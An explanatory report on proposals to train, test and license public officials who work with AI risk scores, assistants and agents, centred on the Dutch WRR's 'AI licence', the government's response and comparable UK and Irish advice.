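# Training and certifying government staff who use AI: the proposals, the evidence and how a scheme would work

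## What officials do with AI, and the terms used for training and certifying them

Public authorities use AI systems to pick out files for inspection, to draft letters and, more recently, to do parts of the administrative work. In most cases an official stands between the system and the citizen, so the outcome depends partly on how well that official judges the system's output. Several advisory bodies have therefore proposed training officials who work with AI, and some would also test them individually and certify those who pass. In 2021 the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government, made the clearest proposal for such certification, an "AI licence".

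Suppose an official in a municipal benefits office opens the file of a man who receives income support and has recently moved house. The file shows a risk score of 82 out of 100, which a statistical model has computed by comparing his file with past cases of overpayment. She must decide whether to investigate. If she does, the man has to hand over his bank statements, and the office may withhold money in the meantime. If she does not, and the claim is wrong, he builds up a debt that he will have to repay. The score cannot settle the matter, because it reflects how often similar files contained errors, not whether this one does. Her review adds little unless she knows what went into the score, checks that the address in the system is current, looks for facts that the model never received, and is willing either to set the score aside or to act on it.

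### Three kinds of use

Scores and rankings, like the one in that file, inform a decision that a person then makes. At the Dutch justice ministry, expert systems and decision support are the third most common category of AI, behind text and image tools (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *AI-Radar 2026*, 2026). The Dutch Legal Aid Board, for example, has been developing a tool that suggests the most suitable lawyers or mediators for a person who needs legal help.

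Interpreting scores is partly a numerical skill. A score of 82 might mean that a claim has an 82 percent chance of containing an error, or only that it ranks above 82 percent of the others, which is much weaker grounds for an investigation. If 3 claims in 100 contain an error, at least 15 of the 18 top-ranked claims contain none. A ranking also determines which claims nobody opens, so an official who sees only the top of the list cannot notice what the model missed further down.

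Generative assistants draft, summarise, translate and answer questions. Dutch central government has its own chat tool, Vlam, which its IT service SSC-ICT built with the intelligence service AIVD. *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026) reports that officials use it mainly for editing, quality checks, translation, brainstorming and summarising, and must keep confidential and privacy-sensitive information out of it. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes a pilot closer to casework, in which caseworkers at the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration use generative AI to draft letters and summarise regulations.

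With an assistant, the official's main task is to compare a text with its source. False statements are easier to catch than omissions, because the official can see the sentence and check it. If a summary of the income-support file leaves out the letter in which the man explained his move, nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. Some tools at the Dutch justice ministry link an answer to the underlying document, which makes the comparison quicker, but the official still has to do it.

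AI assistants are more than office software, because a summary can steer a decision as strongly as a score can. Digital Government's *Government expands position on use of generative AI* (2025) describes Dutch guidelines that give civil servants more freedom, on certain conditions, to use generative AI to speed up permit applications and make decisions more efficiently.

Agents carry out steps themselves. In the benefits office, an agent might request a missing payslip, enter the amount in the file and adjust the monthly payment, and the official might see this only afterwards. Besides checking outputs before they take effect, she then has to decide in advance what the agent may do and where it must stop, and be able to read the record of what it did.

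デジタル庁's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), a status paper from Japan's Digital Agency, announced a trial of the government's AI platform, Gennai, with about 180,000 staff. It also set out a plan for officials without specialist knowledge to turn their working know-how into "skills" for AI agents, and for ministries to share those skills. The agency opened an environment for agents on 20 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). An official who writes a skill is in effect writing a work instruction for colleagues elsewhere, so a mistake in it could spread to other ministries.

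### How many officials use AI

Estimates of how many officials use AI depend heavily on what a survey counts as use. At the high end, ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) bases its figure on a poll of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The research firm Public First ran the poll for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, with sponsorship from Google, which sells AI to governments. Gallup's figure for the United States is lower. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis reports that 43 percent of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year at the end of 2025, up from 17 percent in mid-2023. Only 21 percent used it daily or several times a week.

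The largest survey, the British Civil Service People Survey, instead measured how much time AI saves. It drew 343,961 responses in autumn 2025, and 27 percent of respondents said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, as Dunton (2026) reports in *People Survey 2025*. That figure leaves out officials who use AI every day but save no time. At the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, the share was 22 percent.

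Japan's Digital Agency surveyed 6,439 staff in August and September 2026. Of these, 3,078 (48 percent) used the AI service Gennai at least weekly. Another 3,361 used it rarely or never, but 994 of them said they regularly used another AI service. Including them, about 63 percent of respondents regularly used AI. The respondents may not be typical of the 180,000 staff in the trial.

Dutch figures are patchier. In a poll by the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid among its own staff, almost 80 percent said they sometimes used AI, including privately at home, and nearly a third used it daily. *Technologie en AI in het werk* (Lubberman, 2026), a study by the research bureau Regioplan, found that 56 percent of 267 municipal employees, most of them over 50 and in office jobs, used generative AI. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) gives a nearly identical 55 percent,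 but this adds little support because it comes from a survey of municipal IT decision-makers, who were estimating their colleagues' use. Uniserver, the company that commissioned the survey, sells digital infrastructure.

Some public servants use AI without their employer's knowledge. Mikalef and colleagues interviewed 31 public servants and experts across eight administrations, and found that employees switch between official and commercial tools as convenient, often without formal approval. Dutch public bodies have become more open about the subject. TNO Vector's *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI* (2026) reports that government communication about generative AI rose tenfold in a year. Still, a training scheme that covers only the tools an employer has bought will miss some of the AI tools its staff use.

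A larger gap is that these numbers mostly concern chat assistants, and none of the percentages above is specific to officials who work from a risk score. The official in the benefits office could open scored files all day and honestly answer that she never uses AI, if nobody has told her where the score comes from.

Many users have already seen the tools fail. Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025) reports that more than 40 percent of surveyed British public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs had met errors that generative AI caused in their work. In Japan, 949 of the 3,078 weekly users reported answers of low accuracy or reliability. O'Sullivan's *Using it, not trusting it* (2026) reports average trust in AI of 4.5 out of 10 in a small Scottish survey of 130 public-sector staff. These answers show that staff know errors occur, but not whether they would spot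 one in their own work. Self-assessment is a poor guide to that. At the Dutch justice ministry, half of the staff polled rated their own AI skills as sufficient or better, while about 29 percent had attended any training or information session. The ministry suggests that people may learn more by trying tools out than from general courses, which may well be right, but a poll cannot show how much they learned.

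### The human check and its two failures

*Human oversight* means that a person checks an AI system's output or operation and can correct, reject or stop it. An official who sees a system's score but has neither the time nor the authority to depart from it is therefore not exercising oversight.

Governments rely on this check for several reasons. A person can use facts that never reached the model, such as the letter about the move. A citizen who objects to a decision needs someone who can explain it and answer for it. The public also seems to want the check. When a research bureau questioned 150 residents for the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, they supported AI in administrative processes but were more critical where it affected them personally. The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax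 authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, shows how much is at stake.

The check can fail in two ways. *Over-reliance* means accepting AI advice that is wrong. It often stems from *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation, or its lack of a warning, despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, an official may pass over payslips that plainly contradict a claim because the system gave the claim a low score. *Under-reliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right. An official who has been misled by a few wrong scores may start to ignore all of them, including those that would have led her to a real error.

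Measuring only one of these failures gives a misleading result. Suppose a system recommends either investigating the claimant or leaving them alone in each of 100 files, and 80 of its recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. Three reviewers go through the files, and rejecting a recommendation means doing the opposite.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice caught (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
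|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Reads the files | 14 | 8 | 86 |

The reviewer who rejects everything would come top in a test that counted only errors caught, but she also rejects all 80 sound decisions. The one who accepts everything scores 80 without reading anything. Readers need both middle columns to see that only the third reviewer is doing the job. She accepts 6 of the 20 errors, an over-reliance rate of 30 percent, and rejects 8 of the 80 sound decisions, an under-reliance rate of 10 percent.

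Even her value depends on the system. Let *w* be the share of advice that is wrong, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate. A reviewer improves on the machine alone, in the plain count of correct decisions, when

w × (1 − o) > (1 − w) × u.

The left side is the share of decisions she repairs, and the right side is the share she spoils. With 20 percent of the advice wrong, she repairs 140 decisions in 1,000 and spoils 80. If a better system gives wrong advice in only 2 percent of cases and her habits stay the same, she repairs 14 in 1,000 and spoils 98. That is worthwhile only if a repaired decision matters at least seven times as much as a spoiled one. It might, if the repair spares a family a baseless fraud inquiry, but the office would have to justify that weighting.

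Neither rate is easy to observe in daily work, because nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. An examiner can address this with a *seeded error*, a wrong AI output deliberately placed among real or realistic cases, and record whether the reviewer catches it. The set must also contain sound outputs, or a reviewer could score well by rejecting everything.

### Certificates, certification and licences

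*AI literacy*, in the EU AI Act, covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. The term is broad, and organisations under the Dutch justice ministry told the ministry that they found both the definition and the expectations unclear. It also covers more than the skill of the third reviewer in the table, so an official may be able to explain how a language model works and still accept every wrong score.

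Not every document called a certificate shows that its holder is competent. A *certificate of attendance* records only that someone took a course. *Certification of persons* is a formal finding that someone is competent, made after testing them against a set standard. A *licence* is a certificate that a person must hold to be allowed to do a task.

A licence differs from certification mainly in what happens when someone fails. If the official in the benefits office fails a certification test, her manager can leave her on the same files while she practises, but if the office requires a licence, she has to stop and someone else must take over her caseload that week. A licensing scheme therefore needs an authority that can issue and withdraw licences, and enough licensed staff to keep the work going.

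All of these documents concern people. Other certificates concern a product, such as a risk-scoring system that meets a technical standard, or an organisation, such as a municipality that has proper procedures for managing its AI. Under the AI Act, the municipality is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A *high-risk system* is one in a category to which the Act attaches extra duties, including many uses in benefits, policing and migration. Road haulage has the same three kinds of check, since the lorry is inspected, the company holds an operating permit and the driver holds a driving licence. One kind does not replace another, so a benefits office with a certified scoring system may still have nobody on its staff who would notice a wrong score.

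## The Dutch Scientific Council's proposal for an AI licence, and the government's response

The WRR proposed its AI licence to close this gap between approved systems and untested users. The council is independent and gives non-binding advice to the government and parliament, mainly on long-term questions. The Crown appoints its members, who are professors in fields such as economics, law and public administration. The council normally chooses its own topics, but the cabinet had asked for its advice on AI in 2018.

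The report, *Opgave AI*, appeared in Dutch in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021) summarised it in English in *Mission AI*. Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers (2023) published a full English book, also called *Mission AI*, which drew on interviews with more than 170 experts. They adapted the text for readers abroad but did not update it, so the proposal dates from a time when the typical examples of AI were risk scores, police software and care robots, and few officials had an AI assistant.

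The report compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, technologies that changed society only after decades of rules, training and infrastructure. The council drew ten recommendations and a closing one from that history. The licence is part of recommendation 4, on the skills of people who work with AI, including doctors, teachers and company staff as well as officials. Recommendation 1 also discusses training for government staff. The council wanted technical and non-technical employees to know enough to ask each other the right questions.

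### From human error to certification

The WRR reasoned that even when a system works properly and complies with ethical guidelines, things can go wrong because its users do not know how to handle it or no longer question it. Product tests cannot detect this problem. Leaving the final decision to a human does not solve it, because automation bias sets in, especially under pressure. Prins and colleagues added that professionals who rely on a system for years may lose the ability to question it, and would then be responsible for decisions they no longer really make.

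The council did not want users to distrust all machine advice. In one of its examples, the Crime Anticipation System, a Dutch police tool, sent officers to public parks to prevent car theft. Thieves tend to steal cars where people gather, and people gather in parks, but cars are not allowed to drive there. Any officer could see that this advice was useless. But other advice that looks odd may reflect a real pattern that nobody had noticed, and an officer who ignored everything odd would miss it.

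To tell the two apart, according to the WRR, users need to know what the system can and cannot do, its margins of error, whether it produces more false positives or false negatives, and the difference between correlation and causation.

The man whose file showed a risk score of 82 had recently moved. People who have just moved may appear more often in records of past overpayments, perhaps because the office was slow to process their new addresses. That correlation is a good reason to check his address, but it does not show that moving made him claim too much, let alone that he hid anything.

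Whether a system tends to flag sound claims or miss faulty ones matters just as much. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims contain an error, and two systems each misjudge 40 claims. The first flags 80 claims, of which 35 are sound, and misses 5 faulty ones. The second flags 20 claims, of which 5 are sound, and misses 35 faulty ones. Both are 96 percent accurate. An official who uses the first system should be sceptical of its flags, since almost half of them are wrong. She can take the second system's flags more seriously, but she should regularly check some of the files it did not flag.

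To make sure that users know what they should about AI, the council wanted AI products to be licensed in a similar way to medicines, which manufacturers must supply with a leaflet about side effects. It wanted organisations that use AI to be able to obtain certificates, as organisations already can for the way they handle chemicals or produce food. It argued that individual users need certification too, as electricians, healthcare professionals and chartered accountants do.

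Recommendation 4 ends with two concrete actions. One is the certificate or licence. The other is for auditors and supervisors to look explicitly at how people and machines work together. The second has had much less attention, but it would be easier to start with because it needs no new exam or register. An auditor can find out how many minutes a caseworker has for each file and how often she departs from the score.

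### Who would need a licence, and what it would test

The council wanted to license only some of the people who come into contact with AI. Everybody uses electricity, it pointed out, but only people with special responsibilities need a qualification to work on it. The two English versions differ on who would need a licence.

Prins and colleagues write that people who use AI in a way that affects citizens' lives "should be required" to obtain some form of licence. In the book, the WRR wanted proof of knowledge and skills from a wider group, namely everyone who works actively with the technology or is responsible for its deployment. But it left open whether a licence should be compulsory, and whether the developer, the organisation or the end user should hold it. It expected the answer to differ between, for example, a care robot and a purely algorithmic application.

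The difference affects who would need to qualify. A caseworker who uses a risk score to decide on investigations would need to qualify under either version. The book's wording also covers a press officer who polishes texts with an AI assistant all day, because she works actively with AI, though she makes no decisions about citizens. The head of department who bought the scoring system and set the threshold for an investigation affects more people than any single caseworker, but he may never open the system himself. The book clearly includes him, while it is unclear whether the summary would count him as a user. A sensible rule would probably combine the summary's focus on citizens with the book's inclusion of whoever is responsible for the system.

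Only the summary describes a licence in the strict sense. The book would also accept certification that does not bar anyone from the work.

Prins and colleagues stressed that a licence enables as well as restricts, because it gives its holder knowledge and confidence. They made this point because the WRR saw public bodies becoming wary of algorithms in general, and missing chances to improve their work, after the childcare benefits scandal and the court ruling against SyRI, a system that searched for welfare fraud. A licence might reassure an official that she is allowed to use a tool and knows how. But if only two of an office's twelve caseworkers can get one, the other ten will experience the scheme as a ban.

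Under the proposal, practice would count for more than theory. Most existing courses taught general knowledge, but the WRR compared learning to use AI with learning to dive, which requires some theory but mainly time in the water. Prins and colleagues made the same point with the driving test. A learner driver practises until she has a feel for the car and notices when something is wrong, and they wanted AI users to develop a similar sense.

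The book adds several requirements that the summary leaves out. Licence holders should be able to judge whether the necessary safeguards are being followed. They should learn set procedures for complex situations and emergencies, and know when to solve a problem themselves and when to call an expert. Because AI changes quickly, they should all continue their education in some form.

An emergency in a benefits office may be hard to recognise. Suppose the scores for one neighbourhood are twice as high on Monday as they were on Friday. A caseworker with this training would suspect a fault in the data or a new version of the model, and would know whom to call and whether she may set the scores aside until someone has investigated. A general course on how machine learning works would not teach her these things.

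### Electricians, drivers and accountants

Recommendation 4 relies heavily on comparisons with other professions and cites no trial in which certified users made better decisions than uncertified ones. The case for it therefore depends largely on how well those comparisons hold.

The comparison with electricians is a good argument for protecting third parties. A family cannot judge the wiring behind its walls but suffers if the wiring is bad. A benefits claimant is in much the same position, since he cannot see how carefully the official reviewed his score. The comparison also supports the council's point that a technology everyone uses may need only a limited number of qualified people.

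The comparison with electricians is less helpful for deciding what the test should measure. An electrician works to a technical code, and an inspector can check whether the installation meets it. No such code sets how many wrong scores a competent caseworker should catch, or how many sound ones she may reject. A caseworker also usually cannot look inside the model or change it, whereas an electrician can open up the installation and repair it.

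Driving is closer to using AI in this respect, because a driver also operates a machine that somebody else built. The comparison also supports the emphasis on practice, since people learn to brake by doing it. But driving is a more stable task than using AI. The pedals are in the same place in almost every car, so a test taken in one car is good evidence that someone can drive another. A supplier can retrain a scoring model over a weekend, after which a score of 82 may mean something different. Someone who has learned to judge one model may also have little idea how the next one fails.

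Aviation deals with this by qualifying pilots for particular types of aircraft and retesting them at intervals. The WRR named pilot's licences among the examples worth studying, and its demand for continuing education fits this approach. An AI licence like this would apply to a particular system, or a family of similar ones, and would lapse if the system changed substantially. It would be more informative than a general licence, but a municipality with five AI systems might need five tests and would have to repeat some of them after each major update.

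A bigger problem for the comparison is that caseworkers' errors are harder to detect than car crashes. A crash is visible at once, and investigators can usually find out what happened, so over the years governments can see which mistakes new drivers make and adapt the test. When a caseworker wrongly clears a claim, the error may stay hidden until the claimant has built up a large debt. When a caseworker starts a baseless investigation, it ends without a finding, and the office is unlikely to record that as a mistake.

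The WRR described the same difficulty in recommendation 6, on feedback. A recruitment algorithm gets no information about good candidates it rejected, because nobody sees them do the job. When an algorithm advises on a pupil's next school, the result may not be known for years, and even then it is hard to say whether the advice was wrong or the pupil worked harder. The council did not apply this point to the licence, but it applies there too. An examiner cannot wait for accidents to show whether a caseworker spots wrong scores, and will need to plant errors deliberately.

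The council's own discussion of self-driving cars shows a further limit of licensing. The WRR observed that a driver who is supposed to take over in an emergency cannot react in time, so making that person responsible achieves little. A driving test would not change this, and a licence would do little for caseworkers who get ninety seconds per file, because even the most skilled reviewer would not have time to read the payslips.

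The closest comparison may be with chartered accountants, whom the WRR mentions only in passing. An accountant who audits a company judges documents that other people prepared, and mistakes can stay hidden for years, yet the profession still trains and examines its members. But an auditor comes from outside the company and can refuse to approve its accounts, while a caseworker who sets aside a score usually has to justify the decision to a manager with targets to meet.

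The licence could still be a good idea, but these points suggest that it would have to be narrower than a driving licence, with more frequent tests, and that it would not be enough on its own. The council also expected other measures to be needed. Its account of how society learned to live with the car lists driving tests alongside seat belts, insurance, number plates and traffic rules.

### The cabinet's answer

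The Dutch cabinet (2022) replied in a letter to parliament of 7 October 2022, signed by six ministers and state secretaries. It agreed with the council that AI has a broad effect on society. An annex, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*, goes through the recommendations one by one.

On recommendation 4, the cabinet agreed that the interaction between people and technology deserves special attention with AI, but it announced no certification scheme. It pointed to three initiatives already under way. The first was the EU AI Act, then still a draft, which would oblige organisations to assign human oversight to someone with suitable competence, training and authority. The cabinet expected future technical standards to clarify when a person is "suitable", and promised to follow that work closely. The other two were the ELSA labs, which study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI, and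 training modules from the Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership of companies, public bodies and universities.

These three measures fall short of what the council had asked for. Waiting for standards was defensible, because they might eventually define the competence that a licence would test, but staff would still have to be examined. The labs do research rather than certify caseworkers. The Dutch cabinet gave care workers, teaching professionals and the creative industry as examples of the modules' audience, and did not mention officials who decide on benefits or permits.

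The cabinet did have plans for training officials, but it described them under recommendation 1. The government's digital academy, RADIO, had held a webinar on algorithms for public administrators and given masterclasses on AI and big data at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. It was also about to expand its online courses. The cabinet promised to improve managers' and staff's knowledge of the law and public values as they apply to algorithms. These plans provided for training, but the response mentions no test at the end of it, which left open whether officials would be able to do their work better afterwards.

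The Dutch cabinet neither accepted nor rejected the proposed licence. It did accept the council's advice to set up a public register of government algorithms, and promised to make it compulsory by law eventually. It turned down a separate coordination centre for AI, as the responsible minister later confirmed.

### What happened in parliament and afterwards

A committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, discussed the response on 25 January 2023. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), only four members attended. Van Weerdenburg, of the right-wing PVV, called the response window dressing and complained that parliament had waited a year for it. She had expected a plan with dates for carrying out the recommendations, but she pressed only one of them, the coordination centre.

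Rajkowski, of the liberal VVD, raised the licence, using the council's term *AI-brevet*. *Brevet* is also the Dutch word for a pilot's or diver's certificate. Two mathematicians at Delft University of Technology had told her that they wanted to go further and create a profession of AI engineer, whose members would learn to code and pass tests on values and human rights. Rajkowski supported this idea and asked the minister to respond.

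Her question moved the discussion away from the council's main concern, because AI engineers build systems and recommendation 4 is mostly about the people who use them. Better engineers might well produce better risk scores, but the caseworkers who receive the scores would be no better at judging them.

Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, answered that the technical universities had trained AI specialists for years but had no separate certificate for them. She added that the AI Coalition was working on a certificate called "AI for business and government", for professionals who want to use AI at work and people who make decisions about it. She agreed that certification could be a very important safeguard and said she would ask the universities for their ideas. Rajkowski had not known about the Coalition's work and was satisfied with the answer.

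According to the Tweede Kamer record, the chair ended the meeting by reading out five government commitments, on the environmental effects of digital technology, tainted data, cooperation between regulators, a survey of digital skills and a European treaty on AI. They did not include the minister's promise to consult the universities, so members had no formal commitment on certification to hold her to.

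The council's summary also described a requirement for people whose use of AI affects citizens, whereas by January 2023 the government was referring to a certificate that a partnership outside government would offer to interested professionals. The Coalition's certificate comes with an exam and may be good, but the minister did not propose to require it for handling anyone's benefits. Officials who doubt their own skills are more likely to sign up for it than colleagues who trust every score an AI system gives.

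The minister did not explain why she left out a requirement, but one possible reason appears in her answer to a question about whether the Netherlands could protect human rights more strictly than the AI Act does. According to the Tweede Kamer record, she thought heavier national rules would harm the country's position and preferred to persuade other member states. A compulsory Dutch licence would have raised the same objection.

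In the following years the government's documents treated AI skills mainly as a matter for organisations and the labour market. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Blauwdruk AI-geletterdheidsprogramma* is a template that organisations can use to draw up their own AI literacy programmes and meet the requirements of the AI Act. The ministry deliberately kept it general because needs depend on an organisation's size and how much AI it uses. The Dutch data protection authority has also published guides on AI literacy. A municipality can use documents like these to plan its training, but it still has to decide for itself whether to test anyone.

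A government paper of 14 November 2025, published in the Tweede Kamer series, still lists the 2022 response among the documents that make up Dutch AI policy. On skills, it mentions retraining and an ambition to have one million digitally trained professionals. That target covers only the number of people who can do digital work, so a municipality could not use it to judge whether its own caseworkers can recognise a wrong score. The civil service cuts of 2026 have not made it easier to free up staff for a test.

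### What other Dutch advisers asked for

The Council for Public Administration (ROB), which advises on how government functions, had looked at a related problem in *Sturen of gestuurd worden*, a report on governing with data. It made nine recommendations, and the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2023) reported on their progress in June 2023. The first was for expertise and strategy on data technology at the highest political and administrative level. Others concerned stronger watchdogs, a consistent legal framework and bringing in knowledge from outside government. The report did not recommend certifying individual officials.

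RADIO responded to the first recommendation by developing courses for the most senior civil servants, which also cover their roles and responsibilities. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior reported growing demand for tailored courses for administrators and managers. The ministry was also setting up a network of chief data officers and exploring one for chief privacy officers.

The ROB and the WRR thus started from opposite ends of the hierarchy, and their proposals fit together well because people at both levels need training. A caseworker may notice that the scores for one neighbourhood make no sense, but she cannot switch off the system. A director can, but he rarely sees an individual file and needs to understand enough to take her warning seriously.

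The Dutch cabinet cited *Opgave AI* when it asked the Social and Economic Council (SER), in which employers and unions advise the government, for advice on AI and work. Two of the cabinet's three main questions were how AI could raise productivity and how to prevent generative AI from reducing the quality of work. Neither was about certification. The SER published its advice, *AI en werk* (2025), in May. Employers and unions would still have a large stake in any licence, because an official who fails the test may lose part of her job.

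A 2024 exploration looked at a central training house for the civil service, and the WRR returned to the organisation of civil service training in 2025 with a report on expert government. A central training house could help with a licence, because a small municipality or agency can hardly develop a serious practical test for each system by itself. But if the same institution ran the courses and decided who may handle a file, it would have a reason to let its own students pass.

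The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism preferred to halt data-driven profiling until safeguards exist. This position is harder to combine with the licence, because the commission questioned whether government should be using such systems yet. The council proposed rules for who may work with a system, on the assumption that the system is good enough to use.

A skilled reviewer may not be enough. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claims, and 30 claims in each district contain an error. A model sends the benefits office 90 files from the first district and 30 from the second, and one in five of the files sent from each district contains an error. The caseworker investigates all of these files and gets every decision right. She finds 18 errors in the first district and 6 in the second. In the first district, 72 people have to hand over their bank statements even though their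 claims contain no error, compared with 24 in the second.

Claimants in the two districts were equally honest, but the office's records now show three times as many errors in the first. If the supplier uses those records to train the next version of the model, it may flag even more files from that district. The caseworker would pass any test of her judgement on individual files, but she cannot see the problem from the files she handles. Whoever is responsible for the system has to compare the flags across districts and check a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag. The licence would cover that person under the book's definition, but might not under the summary's.

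## What advisory bodies in other countries have recommended

Like the WRR, advisers in Britain and Ireland have looked at the problem of officials who accept whatever an AI system produces. They recommend training, and one wants it to be compulsory, but none proposes licensing individuals. The only one that called for certification wanted to certify the technology.

Four bodies have made recommendations on staff training that are specific enough to compare. The UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advised the prime minister on ethical standards, reported on AI in February 2020. Its chair later sent all fifteen of the report's recommendations to the prime minister's adviser on AI (Evans, 2023). The Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced the committee in October 2025.

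The UK Parliament's House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee spent ten months investigating new technology in policing and the courts, and published *Technology rules?* in March 2022. SCL (2022), a British association for technology law, summarised the recommendations in *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*.

Two Irish advisory councils have dealt with the subject. The AI Advisory Council gives the government independent expert advice on AI. Its first paper, *Advice to Government* (2024), is about facial recognition for the Irish police, An Garda Síochána. The National Economic and Social Council advises on economic and social questions. Its members include representatives of employers, unions, farmers, charities and environmental groups, and the heads of several government departments. Its recommendations on AI are in *Artificial Intelligence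 in Service of Society* (2026).

| Body | Staff to train | Subject | Compulsory? | Test for individuals? | Certificate for individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee on Standards in Public Life (UK, 2020) | Employees of public and private service providers who work with AI systems | Not specified | Providers "should" ensure it | No | No |
| Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee (UK, 2022) | Officers and officials who use advanced technologies, and people who work in the administration of justice | Meaningful interaction with the technology | Yes | No, but inspectors would assess whether users have appropriate training | No, only for tools |
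| AI Advisory Council (Ireland, 2024) | Police who use facial recognition, and judges who approve its use | Interpreting the system's output | In effect, as a condition of access | No | No |
| National Economic and Social Council (Ireland, 2026) | People who oversee AI-assisted decisions, senior public-sector leaders and boards of state bodies | Automation bias and questioning the system; for leaders, also procurement and risk | No, a "core expectation" for leaders | No, only periodic assessments of literacy levels | No |

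In 2024 the European Economic and Social Committee, in which employers, unions and other interest groups advise the EU institutions, concentrated on telling staff that AI systems exist. This is a weaker measure than training them, but it has to come first. According to Global Government Forum's *EU advisory body calls for transparent approach to AI in public services* (2024), the committee wanted public employers to make workers aware of AI monitoring systems, especially those who deal with the systems directly. It also wanted employers and unions to build trust in AI through collective bargaining.

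### Compulsory training for police and courts

The Lords committee made the most detailed British proposal, partly because of what it heard about existing training. Computer Weekly's *Police tech introduced with little scrutiny or training* quotes a witness who told the inquiry that "there's actually very little mandatory training in policing". Products that the police used nationally had national training programmes, but forces bought most other technologies, including facial recognition, locally. The witness said that the College of Policing, the profession's national training provider, could not run courses for these locally bought technologies.

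Suppliers filled some of the gap in training. They know their products well, but officers also need to learn when a product fails, and suppliers have a commercial reason not to dwell on that. UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022) reports that the committee also heard about dubious selling practices and untested claims. A force that relied on a supplier for training could end up teaching its officers the supplier's marketing claims.

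The committee worried that users tended to defer to the machine. Baroness Hamwee, its chair, compared this to the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of branch managers after faulty accounting software showed money missing. The software was not AI, but the scandal is a good argument for training people in the courts as well as the police. If an officer trusts a false match, the prosecutor and the judge can still catch the mistake, provided they know to question the match.

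The committee endorsed principles from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on what makes a person's interaction with technology meaningful, and wanted mandatory training to put them into practice. Such training would be narrower and more useful than training on AI in general, because it would cover what officers do with an output.

SCL lists further recommendations that would make the training more likely to work. The committee wanted tools to show users how certain an output is and encourage them to challenge it. It also asked the Home Office to commission research on how predictive algorithms affect decisions and under what circumstances people engage with the output properly. The request for research suggests that the committee did not yet know what the training should contain, and it recommended a compulsory course before anyone had established which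 kind of course changes behaviour.

The committee also wanted inspections of the procedures for challenging an algorithm's output, including checks on whether users had appropriate training. It did not say how inspectors should judge this, and the easy option would be to check attendance lists.

A more demanding inspection could still cost less than examining everyone. Suppose an inspector gives 40 officers in one force 10 wrong outputs each, mixed in with sound ones, and together they catch 220 of the 400. The force would know that its officers miss almost half of such errors despite their training. It would not know which of its other officers would miss them, and ten errors are too few to judge any one of the 40 with much confidence. Such an inspection tests the training but does not provide the result for each person that a licence would require.

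The Lords committee recommended that a new national body set minimum scientific standards for tools, and that no police force deploy a tool until that body had certified it. After a transition period, the rule would also apply to tools already in use. Unlike the WRR, the committee did not recommend certifying users, and relied on mandatory training and inspection instead.

### The British government's replies

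The UK Government rejected most of the recommendations, including the national body and the certification of tools, in its *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"*, published on 23 June 2022. It argued that certification could work in some contexts but could also "create false confidence and be prohibitively costly", according to Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations*.

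In a Lords debate on 28 November 2022, a critic quoted the government as saying that it lacked the power to make the police and the judiciary take the training, because training was the responsibility of the College of Policing and the Judicial College (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Rules*, 2022).

This argument is serious for judges. Courts regularly rule on whether the government has acted lawfully, and a minister who decided what judges must learn about a police tool could influence their rulings on it. The argument is less convincing for the police. The government itself stressed that Parliament sets the legal framework in which the police work, so Parliament could require officers to train before they use a tool and leave the content of the training to the College.

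In the same debate, the Home Office minister, Lord Sharpe, gave the example of compulsory training in live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. According to Parallel Parliament, he said College of Policing guidance already required chief officers to ensure training in how to respond to an alert, what the technology can do, how it may affect the people it scans, how intrusive it is for each person, and the core principles of human rights.

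The list is more specific than anything in the Lords committee's recommendation, and it starts with what an officer has to do when the system produces an alert. But it covers only live facial recognition. All forces were using facial recognition retrospectively, to identify people in existing images, and Sharpe said that South Wales Police alone made about 100 identifications a month that way. He named no equivalent training requirement for retrospective use, and he did not mention a test at the end of the training for live use.

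In 2020 the Court of Appeal had also ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, in the *Bridges* case. Sharpe described the case as a compliance failure by the force, and the College's guidance followed. This fits the approach that the policing minister, Kit Malthouse, had defended before the committee. He said that the courts should test how the police use algorithms and that new legislation might stifle innovation. But a court acts only when someone brings a case, and a person whom an officer stops because of a risk score may never learn that the score existed.

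Sharpe also reassured the Lords that it is "individuals, not technology, who take the key decisions", and that the officer would always decide whether to arrest. If so, the officer's skill is one of the main safeguards, which is a reason to require training for every tool that can lead to an arrest. The government promised to support work to educate users, but left the decision about most tools to the police.

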